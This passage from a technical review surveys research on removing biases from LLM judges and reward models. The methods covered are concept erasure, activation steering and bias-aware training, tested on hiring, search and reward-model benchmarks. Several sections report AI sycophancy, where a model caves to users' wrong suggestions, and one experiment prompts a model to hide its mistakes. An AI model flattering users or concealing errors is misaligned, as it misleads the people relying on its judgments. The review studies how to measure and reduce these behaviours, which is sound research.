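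BSR ignores verdicts that flip from wrong to correct, so it also includes some instability that isn't bias. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had 384 verdicts go from correct to wrong and 291 from wrong to correct, a net accuracy loss of about 2 percentage points. GPT-3.5-Turbo had 1,087 and 118, a net loss of more than 21 points.

Zhou and colleagues also trained judges to resist these biases by including flawed answers with the same cues in the training data. They trained the generative judge with reinforcement learning, and trained the reward models to score the better answer above all the others. The table compares this approach with ordinary training. JudgeBench is a separate benchmark of general judging ability.

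| Judge and training | BSR | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, cue added | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative, Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% | 37.1% |
| Same, ordinary training | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% | 53.4% |
| Same, bias-aware training | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 49.7% |
| Reward model, Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary | 33.3% | 77.0% | 56.9% | 60.9% |
| Same, bias-aware | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% | 58.3% |
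| Reward model, Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary | 31.2% | 79.8% | 60.0% | 60.6% |
| Same, bias-aware | 9.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% | 56.6% |

The researchers conclude that the training largely preserves general judging ability. The generative judge improved on all four general benchmarks compared with the untrained model, but it scored 0.7 to 3.7 points lower than the same model after ordinary training. Both reward models did better on three of the four benchmarks and worse on JudgeBench. These losses may be partly noise, but the drops on JudgeBench are larger than a two-point margin would allow.

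The accuracy figures also suggest overcorrection. A judge that ignored the cues should be about equally accurate with and without them, but all three bias-aware judges were 5 to 6.5 points more accurate when the cue was present. They may have learned to treat the cue as a sign of the worse answer, as it usually was in their training data. The filtering could explain some of the rise, because it kept pairs where Gemini could still identify the better answer. Testing on pairs where the better answer is longer or more confident would help settle this, but for the rewritten biases the benchmark always puts the cue on the worse answer.

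More bias-aware data did not help the generative judge. With one bias-aware pair for every four ordinary ones, its BSR was 10.8% and its agreement with human preferences on RMB, another general benchmark, was 60.7%. With equal numbers of each, BSR was 11.9% and agreement on RMB fell to 53.2%.

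## What erasure and steering cost in general ability

Most experiments on the side effects of activation edits measure things like knowledge exam scores or writing quality rather than judging accuracy. An experiment on models that screen job applicants comes closest to measuring judging accuracy.

### Removing race and gender from hiring decisions

Karvonen and Marks asked models whether to interview the candidate described in each of 111 real IT résumés. They changed only the names and pronouns, to signal race and gender, and measured bias as the difference in interview rates between groups. Every prompt included one of four instructions not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the gap was about 2 percentage points or less in the four open models. Adding a company's name, location and description of its culture increased the gap in Mistral Small 24B to 11 points. Averaged over the four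 instructions, the largest gap in any model was 12 points, though some combinations of model, context and instruction reached 15. The biases consistently favoured Black and female candidates.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias. Changing the candidate's race or gender flipped Claude 4 Sonnet's decision on 63 résumés, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

To remove the bias from the open models, the researchers estimated race and gender directions from short synthetic scenarios instead of résumés, then applied affine editing along both directions at every layer. The gap fell below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1. On anonymised résumés, models favoured candidates who listed an alumni network at a historically Black college, such as Howard University, over those who listed Georgetown or Emory. The edit removed most of this bias too, even though the researchers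 had not used college affiliation to find the directions.

Deleting the candidate's name can work well, although it would not remove other clues, such as a college. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found that five models favoured women when scoring candidates for Japanese companies, even when told to ignore names and gender. Deleting the name removed nearly all of the effect in four of the models, without causing score changes unrelated to gender. The comparison left out GPT-4o, which refused to answer in 42% of cases.

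Karvonen and Marks checked for damage by testing the edited models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, and by comparing the share of candidates the models accepted before and after the edit. All changes in the table are in percentage points.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Change in MMLU | Change in acceptance, simple prompts | Change in acceptance, realistic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
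| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% | −0.10 | −1.4 | −6.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% | −0.48 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% | −1.11 | +1.8 | +3.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% | −3.71 | −0.7 | +13.5 |

According to the paper's summary, acceptance rates changed by at most 1.8 points, but this applies only to the simple prompts, where the models accepted 86 to 95% of candidates and had little bias to remove. With realistic prompts, Gemma-3 12B's acceptance rate rose 13.5 points, from 53.5% to 67.0%. The researchers attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, but that is unlikely to explain the whole rise. If the average race gap was at most 12 points and the groups were equally large, raising White candidates to the rate of Black candidates would add at most 6 points to the average. Raising men to the rate of women would add about 6 more. That makes about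 12 points in total, so the edit probably also made the model more lenient towards everyone.

Neither measure shows whether the models still chose the best candidates. Gemma-2 27B accepted 79.6% of candidates before the edit and 79.3% after it, but the rates would be the same if it had rejected a completely different fifth of them after the edit. The experiment can't show whether selection got better or worse, because it had no reference labels for candidate quality and its prompts typically lacked a detailed job description.

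The size and direction of hiring bias also change between models, so a developer should measure the bias before deciding to edit. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen models on more than 24,000 pairs of applications each. OpenAI's 2023 model favoured White applicants by 2.12 points, a 2024 model favoured Black applicants by 0.61 points, and the race gap had disappeared by 2026. Editing a model without a gap would risk damaging its other abilities for no benefit, though Karvonen and Marks's results suggest a gap can depend heavily on the prompt.

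### A direction for expertise

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, studied a version of the same hiring task, but looked for the direction of a legitimate signal. They subtracted a model's average activation on novice statements, such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic", from its average on expert ones. They also computed a second direction specific to hiring, from 20 pairs of prompts that described the same job but gave a résumé either from the right field or from another one. Steering along either direction changed how many candidates the models accepted:

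| Model | Direction | Steered away from expertise | Unsteered | Steered towards expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | General | 24.8% | 49.6% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-2 2B | Hiring | 39.4% | 48.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemma-2 9B | General | 52.7% | 78.4% | 78.4% |
| Gemma-2 9B | Hiring | 71.4% | 78.2% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3 8B | General | 41.2% | 95.3% | 98.9% |
| Llama-3 8B | Hiring | 2.7% | 95.3% | 100.0% |

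A direction can have a large effect on a model's decisions even if the model doesn't normally rely on it. In the Gemma models, accepted candidates had higher expertise scores than rejected ones. In Llama-3 8B, rejected candidates often scored higher on the general direction, even though steering along it moved acceptance from 41% to 99%. Fuentes and Mueller found that this model relied more on attributes such as adaptability and teamwork.

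The candidate's race and gender also shifted the models' internal expertise scores, although hiring rates did not differ significantly between groups. This matters for erasure because it affects what the difference between two groups contains. Suppose a developer compares résumés that are identical except for the name. If the model represents one group as more expert, the mean difference will include some of the expertise direction:

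d = v_race + k·v_expertise

Matched pairs can't prevent this, because the model adds the expertise term. That term is part of the bias, but deleting d also removes some information about genuine expertise. The loss may be small. If the two vectors are perpendicular and equally long, and k is 0.2, deleting d leaves 96% of the squared length of the expertise direction. Fuentes and Mueller tested no removal method, so the actual loss is unknown.

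### When the task needs the erased concept

Erasing a concept should lower accuracy more when the task depends on that concept. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (Billa, 2026) used LEACE to erase negation from each of the 12 layers of BERT. One test involved ranking pairs of sentences by whether one follows from the other, which a word like "not" can decide. Erasing negation at layer 6 lowered accuracy on this test from 59% to 45.7%.

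That figure comes from a single layer. The same erasure slightly improved average accuracy across the deeper layers. Billa attributes this improvement to the removal of misleading similarities between sentences. The unedited model was also not very good at the task, considering that guessing would presumably get half of the pairs right.

Billa compared the edit with random edits of matched size, but on a different measure, the distance between the activations of two sentences that differ only in the concept. Erasing negation shrank these distances by 3.0% at layer 6 and 9.9% at layer 11, while the random edits changed them by 0.3% or less. This supports the claim that LEACE removed something specific to negation, but it doesn't show that a random edit would have left accuracy unchanged.

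In document search, by contrast, erasure can greatly improve performance. Search systems often represent each document as a single vector, called an embedding, and look for documents with similar vectors. But the vectors also reflect a text's language or source, so a German court summary may be closer to an unrelated German summary than to a French summary of the same case. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025) used LEACE to erase language or source from ten embedding models. The table shows how often a document's closest match was its counterpart in the other language or source.

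| Documents | Model | Erased concept | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss court summaries, German and Italian | E5-large | Language | 17.5% | 82.6% |
| Swiss court summaries, German and French | E5-base | Language | 17.8% | 74.8% |
| Swiss court summaries, French and Italian | E5-large | Language | 83.1% | 98.3% |
| US Supreme Court summaries, Oyez and Wikipedia | E5-base | Source | 37.1% | 73.7% |

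Erasure helped most where the unwanted concept dominated the embeddings. In the German and French summaries, the direction of greatest variation separated the two languages almost perfectly. Across datasets, the share of variance along this direction correlated at 0.79 with the improvement after erasure.

Fan and colleagues also tested whether their edits hurt performance on unrelated tasks. They fitted one edit to congressional bills and newspapers and another to legal summaries, then applied each to two embedding models. Performance did not fall on legal search, news search or tests of whether two sentences mean the same thing. When they removed different directions, the principal components of the embeddings, the gains were less consistent and scores on unrelated tasks fell sharply.

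Document search is a favourable case for erasure. A court case can appear in any of the languages, so a document's language is only weakly related to its content. The similarity measure also has no weights trained on unedited activations, unlike a judge's frozen readout. Even so, removing the source from English news articles brought no improvement when there were dozens of sources, many with only a handful of articles.

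### Steering for honesty and compassion

Steering can also damage a model's general ability, and the damage depends on how the method decides which activations to move. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, gave Llama-3.3-70B instructions to hide its mistakes or dismiss people's feelings, and used steering to restore honesty or compassion. For each trait, they trained a logistic regression to separate good responses from bad ones. Its weights gave the steering direction, and its decision boundary gave a threshold m along that direction. They compared three methods, where ρ is a token's component along the direction:

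- Uniform steering adds the same vector to every token.
- Target steering changes only tokens with ρ below m, and sets their component to a fixed target s.
- Mirror steering also changes only tokens below m, but adds 2α(m − ρ), so it moves a token further the more it falls short.

The table gives MMLU accuracy at the strengths that the researchers selected for each trait.

| Method | Honesty steering | Compassion steering |
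|---|---|---|
| None | 82.2% | 82.2% |
| Uniform | about 69% | about 75% |
| Target | 65.8% | 78.3% |
| Mirror | 78.9% | 82.1% |

Target steering lowered general-ability scores by 16 points for honesty and only 4 for compassion. The researchers attribute the larger drop to neutral text, such as exam questions, which fell near or below the threshold for honesty. The method therefore treated ordinary tokens as dishonest and moved them to the target. An example with invented numbers shows why mirror steering did better. If the threshold is 12, the target is 20, and α is 4, the strength the researchers used for honesty, uniform steering adds 8.

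| Token | Component before | After uniform | After target | After mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly dishonest | 10 | 18 | 20 | 26 |
| Neutral | 11.8 | 19.8 | 20 | 13.4 |
| Honest | 14 | 22 | 14 | 14 |

Mirror steering moves the dishonest token furthest but barely moves the neutral one. The problem with target steering also depends on the model, since using it for honesty steering preserved ability on Qwen3.6-27B.

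Coherence scores alone would not have revealed the size of the loss. With honesty steering, a model judge rated the responses 87 out of 100 for coherence under target steering and 89 under mirror steering, compared with 95 for an honest model without steering. Yet the two steering methods differed by 13 points on MMLU.

### Side effects on other behaviours

Steering can change behaviours that a knowledge exam doesn't measure. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, defined 67 behaviours, such as concision, thoroughness and admitting uncertainty. They steered Gemma-3 4B, Gemma-3 12B and Qwen2.5-7B, each along about 50 directions that reliably changed the intended behaviour. Another language model scored the outputs from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours.

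In 33 to 50% of the tested pairs, depending on the model, steering one behaviour significantly changed the other. That amounts to 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, while random directions changed scores by about 0.007. These figures cover the full range of strengths at which the models still produced usable text, so a mild edit would have smaller effects. In the two larger models, the strongest tenth of side effects exceeded 0.76 points.

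One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variance in the effects. Behaviours that involve elaboration, such as initiative and depth of explanation, rose together while concision fell, or the reverse. Response length explained at most 19% of the side effects, so the pattern is not just a change in length. A developer who steers a generative judge towards shorter answers might also make its explanations shallower. Ong and colleagues scored written answers rather than verdicts, so it is unclear whether this would make the judge less accurate.

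The side effects were also asymmetric. Steering Gemma-3 4B towards thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of traits where steering towards each significantly affected the other, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs. The cosine between two steering directions can't predict this asymmetry, because it is the same in either order. The cosine explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of five alternative similarity measures explained 23%.

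The overlap between two directions is only a limited guide to whether erasing one is safe. Samanta and colleagues showed how much of one direction remains after another is erased, which determines the effect on a linear score. But when many nonlinear layers follow the edit, a small cosine between the bias direction and a quality direction is much weaker evidence that the edit is safe.

Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better by modelling what the layers do. They used unsteered text to estimate how a change at one layer affects a later one, and trained linear probes to detect each behaviour at the later layer. For the tenth of side effects that their method predicted to be largest, it was right 68 to 78% of the time about whether the behaviour would increase or decrease. Always guessing the more common outcome was right 50 to 58% of the time.

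### What makes an edit cheap or costly

How much ability a model loses depends largely on how closely the erased concept is tied to what the task needs. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested this by gradually increasing the dependence between a concept and one useful variable while keeping others independent of the concept. The erased concept stayed unreadable throughout. The independent variables remained almost perfectly recoverable, but the dependent one lost more information as the dependence grew. This fits the contrast between the language a court summary is written in, which carries little information about the case, and part of speech, which language models need to predict the next word.

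An edit also does more damage to general ability if it moves activations unrelated to the bias. Suppose one group averages 14 along a race direction, the other averages 10, and a chemistry question that mentions no one is at 12.5. Affine editing moves the question by 0.5, to the midpoint of 12, while zeroing moves it by 12.5, to 0, and does so at every layer. This would help explain why zeroing severely impaired the Gemma-3 models, while affine editing lowered their MMLU scores by only 1 to 4 points. Target steering on Llama had a similar problem because it moved neutral tokens a long way.

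Moving a model's activations the same distance in different directions can do different amounts of harm. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) argues that many steering methods implicitly assume that equal changes do equal harm in every direction. Its method estimates the harm for each direction from how the model's activations are normally spread out, then looks for the least disruptive edit that still achieves a chosen amount of steering.

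Researchers need controls to tell whether a drop in ability comes from losing a concept or from disturbing the model. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) uses three: directions of the same length, directions computed after shuffling the labels on the examples, and directions that change the model's outputs on unrelated prompts by the same amount. Karvonen and Marks report no such comparison for their MMLU scores, so the 3.71-point loss in Gemma-3 12B could come from losing information about race and gender or from editing every layer.

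### Why a stable benchmark doesn't establish stable judgment

MMLU tests an edit mostly on text that the edit has little effect on. In the example above, affine editing moves the chemistry question by 0.5 and a résumé at 14 by 2. If the race direction overlaps with expertise, the damage will appear mainly on résumés, and the MMLU score may not change.

MMLU also differs from hiring decisions because each question has one correct option, which a model that knows the answer can often choose by a wide margin. A hiring judge has to choose between candidates who may all be qualified. An edit that halves the weight on relevant experience could reverse many of these close decisions without affecting the model's knowledge of chemistry or law. Its MMLU score would stay the same while it lost discrimination, the signal detection term for the ability to tell stronger candidates from weaker ones.

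A lower exam score doesn't prove that the model's judgment got worse, either. Some MMLU subjects, such as sociology, probably require knowledge about race and gender that a hiring judge doesn't need. Gemma-3 12B might have lost its 3.71 points on questions like these and still rank programmers as well as before.

A direct test would be easy to build, because each résumé pair that Fuentes and Mueller used to find their hiring direction already has one candidate from the right field for the job and one from the wrong field. A developer could make new pairs of this kind without names, run the judge on them before and after the edit, and count how often it picks the candidate from the right field. These pairs would probably be easy for most judges, so the test should also include candidates from the same field whom experienced recruiters have ranked.

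## Removing length, confidence and agreement biases from reward models

Fein and colleagues tested this directly by removing several bias directions from five reward models and measuring how often each model still scored a correct answer above a wrong one. Three of the models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and are based on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-0.6B. The fourth is AllenAI's reward model, also based on Llama-3.1-8B, and the fifth is DeBERTa, which is older and much weaker.

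### The contrast pairs

For each bias, the researchers computed a difference of means and projected it out of the final-layer activation, just before the reward head. When a bias needed several directions, they first made them perpendicular so that the edit would not subtract any overlap twice. The projection strength was 1 in every experiment except the one on stated confidence.

| Bias | One group of answers | The other group |
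|---|---|---|
| Length | Correct solution, rewritten to be longer | The original correct solution |
| Hedging | "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…" | "The answer is…" |
| Position, multiple choice | Chosen option is in a given place, A to D | Chosen option is in another place |
| Position, running text | Question lists the correct option first | Question lists it last |
| Agreement | The answer the user suggested | A different answer |

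The length, hedging and position pairs hold correctness fixed, so those directions can't encode a difference in correctness. The agreement pairs compare two different answers, so if the suggested answers were right more or less often than the alternatives, the agreement direction would also encode correctness.

### Length

For the length test, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered each problem in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, 100 times. For each problem, the researchers picked one correct solution (171 words on average) and one wrong solution (184 words), then had the same model write a longer version of the correct one (477 words). An unbiased reward model would prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often whether it saw the original or the longer version.

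| Model | Concise, before | Concise, after | Verbose, before | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

The four newer models penalised long answers, and their accuracy was 7.5 to 25 points lower when the correct solution was long. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers overcorrecting when they curated the training data to remove a preference for length. The same edit works on a bias for or against length because it deletes the head's weight along the bias direction, whether that weight is positive or negative. It closed most of the accuracy gap in three of the newer models, but only reduced it from 7.5 points to 5.5 in Skywork-Llama-8B.

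The results are harder to interpret outside mathematics. The researchers applied the direction they had found on GSM8K to RewardBench 2, a general benchmark for reward models. In DeBERTa, the rank correlation between score and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07. In the newer models, the correlation started between 0.27 and 0.47 and the edit raised it slightly, with the largest increase in AllenAI's model, from 0.37 to 0.44. Fein and colleagues see this as the intended correction of a penalty on long answers, but it isn't clear that these models needed one, since they already gave longer answers higher scores on this benchmark. A direction learned from padded maths solutions may represent padding more than length in general.

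### Hedging and position

Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model that is competent at a task should rank four versions of an answer in this order: correct and direct, correct but hedged, wrong but hedged, wrong and direct. None of the five models did so reliably. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 9 points in DeBERTa and by 23 to 31 points in the others. After the confidence bias was removed, hedging changed accuracy by between −1.8 and +3.6 points. On multiple-choice maths, for example, Skywork-Llama-8B preferred a hedged correct answer to a direct wrong one 26.5% of the time before the removal and 68.1% after.

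Removing the strong general bias against hedging also uncovered a legitimate signal that the bias had hidden. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B originally scored the direct version of a correct answer higher than the hedged version in 99.7% of cases where it could identify the correct answer and 98.6% of cases where it couldn't. After removal, these figures fell to 65.4% and 33.7%, so the model now favoured hedging mainly when it couldn't identify the correct answer. The reward head is linear, but the layers below it are not, so the activation the head receives can already reflect whether a hedge suits the answer.

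The edit also caused errors. The researchers rank a direct correct answer above its hedged version, but after the edit, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version higher about a third of the time on questions it could answer. A language model trained on these scores might learn to hedge on questions it can answer correctly.

Position bias was largest in DeBERTa, which favoured the last option, while the newer models tended to favour the first. On multiple-choice maths, removing the bias direction reduced the standard deviation of DeBERTa's accuracy across the four positions from 27.7 points to 4.3. The newer models improved much less. The standard deviation fell from 10.8 to 7.9 for AllenAI's model and stayed at about 7.6 for Skywork-Llama-8B. When the options appeared in running text, removal sometimes increased the bias. For Skywork-Qwen-0.6B on MMLU, the accuracy gap between the first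 and last positions grew from 3.3 to 5.5 points.

### Accuracy on RewardBench 2

To check for damage, the researchers ran the edited models on RewardBench 2. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, built it from 1,865 prompts in six domains, including factuality, mathematics and safety. On most prompts the reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones, so guessing gives 25%. Average accuracy across the five models was 70.1% before any edit. It was 69.3% after removing length, position or several biases together, and 70.1% after removing hedging. The appendix gives the results for each model:

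| Model | Before | Length removed | Position removed | Hedging removed | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 26.4% | 24.2% | 24.3% | 24.2% | 25.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 69.8% | 69.0% | 69.9% | 69.9% | 68.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 85.4% | 85.4% | 85.3% | 86.0% | 85.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 79.8% | 77.9% | 79.1% | 79.6% | 77.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89.4% | 89.5% | 89.4% | 89.3% | 88.9% |

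These rows average 69.6% for position and 69.8% for hedging, slightly different from the paper's summary. DeBERTa's accuracy was close to chance before the edit, so it could hardly fall further, and including it makes the average loss look smaller. The two strongest models lost at most half a point. AllenAI's model lost 1.9 points when the researchers removed the length bias.

Fein and colleagues conclude that the edits do not significantly degrade accuracy, based on a non-inferiority test with a margin of five points. They chose this margin to match the spread among the top five models on the benchmark's leaderboard. In the results that Malik and colleagues published, the top five range from 84.1% to 79.5%. But the difference between leading models is a poor guide to how much accuracy a developer can accept losing. An edit that lowered the top model's accuracy by 4.6 points would bring it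 down to fifth place and could still pass the test.

Some of the models could probably pass a stricter test on the same data. If an edit flips 5% of a model's verdicts, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy over 1,865 prompts is about one point either way. With a two-point margin, the two larger Skywork models would pass after every edit in the table, but AllenAI's model would fail after length removal. A one-point margin would need an interval about half as wide, which takes about four times as many prompts.

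A large drop in accuracy in one domain can also have little effect on the average. Fein and colleagues report an average of 89.4% for Skywork-Llama-8B, compared with 84.1% on the leaderboard, probably because they weight every prompt equally while the leaderboard weights every domain equally. Only 160 prompts test whether an answer follows precise instructions, so a 20-point drop in accuracy on these would lower the average over all prompts by only 1.7 points.

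Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the rewards. In Skywork-Qwen-8B, combined removal left accuracy at 85.4% but cut the average score gap between good and bad answers from 10.7 to 5.5. Fein and colleagues interpret such narrowing as a sign that spurious differences have been removed. But Lamparth and colleagues, a group that shares members with Fein's, point out that the scale of the rewards affects training. Reinforcement learning usually balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the original model, so halving all the rewards has the same effect as doubling the penalty. They recommend reporting the spread of rewards before and after an edit.

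They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful removal from one that lowers true quality or shifts the bias to another feature. This holds even if the true quality of every answer in the set is known. Their proof uses the same edited reward model to train four language models. The reward model's benchmark results are identical in all four cases, but some of the trained models improve and others get worse. This can happen because training produces new answers, in which features such as length and confidence may be related to quality differently than in the benchmark.

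### Choosing the best of 64 answers

Best-of-N sampling is closer to how developers use reward models, because the reward model has to choose among many answers to the same prompt. Fein and colleagues generated 64 answers to each GSM8K question with a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and had each reward model pick one. They estimated a new length direction on 512 questions and tested the effect of removing it on 807 others. The average accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

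Almost all of this gain came from DeBERTa, which improved from 32.8% to 36.4%. The other four models changed by 0.2 points or less. They had little length bias to remove, since the correlation between score and length among answers to the same question was at most 0.03 in absolute value, compared with 0.30 for DeBERTa. The experiment therefore shows that removing the bias did little harm to the newer models on mathematics, but not that it helped them.

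The researchers repeated the test on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended prompts. An automatic judge compared the answers that the edited and unedited reward models chose, and the researchers statistically adjusted the results for length. The edited versions of four models won between 51.5% and 54.4% of comparisons. AllenAI's edited model won only 46.2%, although the edit had moved its correlation with length closer to zero, from −0.06 to −0.01.

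Lamparth and colleagues count AllenAI's result as a failure. Either the edit overcorrected or the model now relies more on another bias that nobody measured. They recommend trying weaker versions of an edit that fails. If partial removal improves the results, full removal was too strong. If no strength helps, the direction probably contains real information about quality. They did not run this test on AllenAI's model. The AlpacaEval direction could plausibly contain such information, because the researchers built it by comparing the two longest answers to each prompt with the two shortest, without matching them for quality.

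Best-of-N also revealed a weakness in the method from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, which corrects scores instead of activations. The correction reduced the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across answers pooled from all AlpacaEval prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Best-of-N compares only answers to the same prompt, so the pooled figure is misleading for that use.

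### Stated confidence

The experiment on stated confidence is the clearest case of a direction that carries both a bias and a legitimate signal. Fein and colleagues added a low, medium or high confidence label to each correct answer and recorded which label the reward model scored highest. They then correlated that label with whether the model could pick out the correct answer without any labels. A well-calibrated reward model would prefer high confidence on questions it can answer and low confidence on the others. The table shows this correlation after the confidence directions were removed at three strengths.

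| Model | Before | Half strength | Full strength | 1.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full removal more than doubled the correlation in Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it by almost two thirds in Skywork-Llama-8B. A likely explanation is that a model's preference for a label combines a general bias toward confident language with an assessment of whether confidence is justified for the particular answer. If the general bias dominates, the model nearly always prefers the same label, and removing the direction gives the assessment more influence. If the assessment already has a strong influence, removal takes away part of it. The researchers had expected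 this difference between strongly and weakly biased models.

At half strength, Skywork-Llama-8B kept its correlation and AllenAI's model improved. At 1.5 times full strength, the edit reverses the component instead of deleting it, which may replace a general preference for one label with a preference for another. That strength destroyed the correlation in both larger Skywork models. The best strength therefore depends on the model, and a developer needs labelled examples to find it. With only five models, it is hard to say what determines it. The two models that lost correlation under full removal started with the highest correlations, but they are also the only two based on Llama.

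This loss did not show up on RewardBench 2. Removing the confidence directions, presumably at full strength, left Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy at 89.4%. Most answers in the benchmark don't end in a confidence label, so it hardly tests what the edit changed.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Papadatos and Freedman (2024) made an earlier attempt to reduce it in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They trained a linear classifier to detect sycophancy from a reward model's activations, and subtracted a multiple of the classifier's output from the reward. They tested this on feedback about poems that the user claimed to like or dislike. When the original reward model chose among up to 32 responses, the feedback followed the user's opinion more closely as the number of responses grew. With the corrected reward, the feedback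 followed the user's opinion less.

With a linear head, projection amounts to the same kind of penalty, except that the head's weight on the direction determines the size of the penalty. Papadatos and Freedman left the trade-off between control and performance to future work, and Fein and colleagues measured part of it in their agreement experiment.

They added a suggestion to each question, such as "I think the answer is 12", and measured two rates. The caving rate is how often the reward model switched to a wrong answer the user suggested, among questions where it could identify the correct answer unaided. The help rate is how often it switched to the correct answer when the user suggested it, among questions it got wrong unaided. The table averages the results over four question sets.

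| Model | Caving rate, before | Caving rate, after | Help rate, before | Help rate, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 67.3% | 64.4% | 43.5% | 29.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 45.6% | 34.8% | 47.3% | 25.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 25.8% | 18.3% | 43.6% | 25.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 51.9% | 50.1% | 81.8% | 28.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 29.3% | 24.5% | 39.2% | 26.5% |

In every model, the help rate fell by more than the caving rate. Both rates fell in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and the caving rate never fell alone. The worst case was AllenAI's model on multiple-choice maths, where the help rate fell from 96.3% to 27.6% while the caving rate rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

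A lower help rate isn't necessarily a fault, because some developers would want a judge that ignores the user's suggestion completely, and such a judge would have rates near zero in both situations. But a suggestion can be useful evidence when the judge can't work out the answer, so whether the edit is worthwhile depends on how often the judge is right unaided. If the judge is right on 80% of questions unaided, half of all suggestions are correct, and the edit has no other effects, then with the rates in the table Skywork-Qwen-8B would gain about one percentage point of accuracy and AllenAI's model would lose about five.

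### Simple and complex biases

Fein and colleagues divide biases into simple ones, which they could reduce by removing a direction, and complex ones, which resist this. They classify length, hedging and position biases as simple, and agreement and sensitivity to model style as complex. To measure the style bias, they scored how typical 4,800 answers were of each of ten language models, compared with the other nine, and correlated these scores with the rewards. The average size of the correlations was only about 0.1, but the correlation between Skywork-Qwen-0.6B's rewards and the style of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached 0.37. The researchers argue that removing a single direction can't correct this bias because its effect depends on the prompt and is mixed up with content.

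For separate evidence of the division, they ran INLP on the final-layer activations and compared the first two classifiers it trained for each bias. The table gives the range of AUC (0.5 is chance) across the five models.

| What the classifier detects | First classifier | After removing one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.84–1.00 | 0.51–0.77 |
| Hedging | 0.81–1.00 | 0.52–0.56 |
| Position | 0.64–0.94 | 0.51–0.54 |
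| Model style | 0.66–0.85 | 0.53–0.62 |
| Agreement with wrong or right suggestions | 0.49–0.77 | 0.38–0.53 |

For the simple biases, one direction usually held most of what a linear classifier could use. The main exception was length in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, where the second classifier still reached an AUC of 0.77. Style is not classed as a simple bias, but it behaved much like one in Skywork-Qwen-0.6B, where its AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.53 after one direction was removed.

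The agreement row reports a different test from the other rows. For length, the classifier had to tell answers with the cue from answers without it, but for agreement, both groups of answers agreed with the user, and the classifier had to tell wrong agreement from right. The classifier's poor performance is good evidence that right and wrong agreement share a signal in the final layer, but it doesn't show that agreement itself is complex. Agreement could lie along a single direction that is easy to find and delete, and deleting it would still remove both right and wrong agreement.

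"Complex" therefore covers two problems: a bias may need several directions, so a developer can remove more of them, or its direction may carry something useful, so that removing more directions would only add to the damage. Stated confidence in Skywork-Llama-8B had the second problem, even though the researchers group confidence with the biases that linear removal can treat.

### Could an edit separate wrong agreement from right?

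Experiments on chat models suggest that the choice of contrast pairs and layer matters. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) steered Llama-3-8B-Instruct away from agreement, using the mean difference between agreeing and disagreeing. He presented both sides of each topic to find cases where the model agreed with both, such as "cats are better than dogs" and the reverse. Steering reduced this kind of agreement by 89% and agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. Before steering, both rates were at least 93%. The model's activations for the two kinds of agreement lay in largely different subspaces, but the steering direction overlapped equally with both, so it could not target only one.

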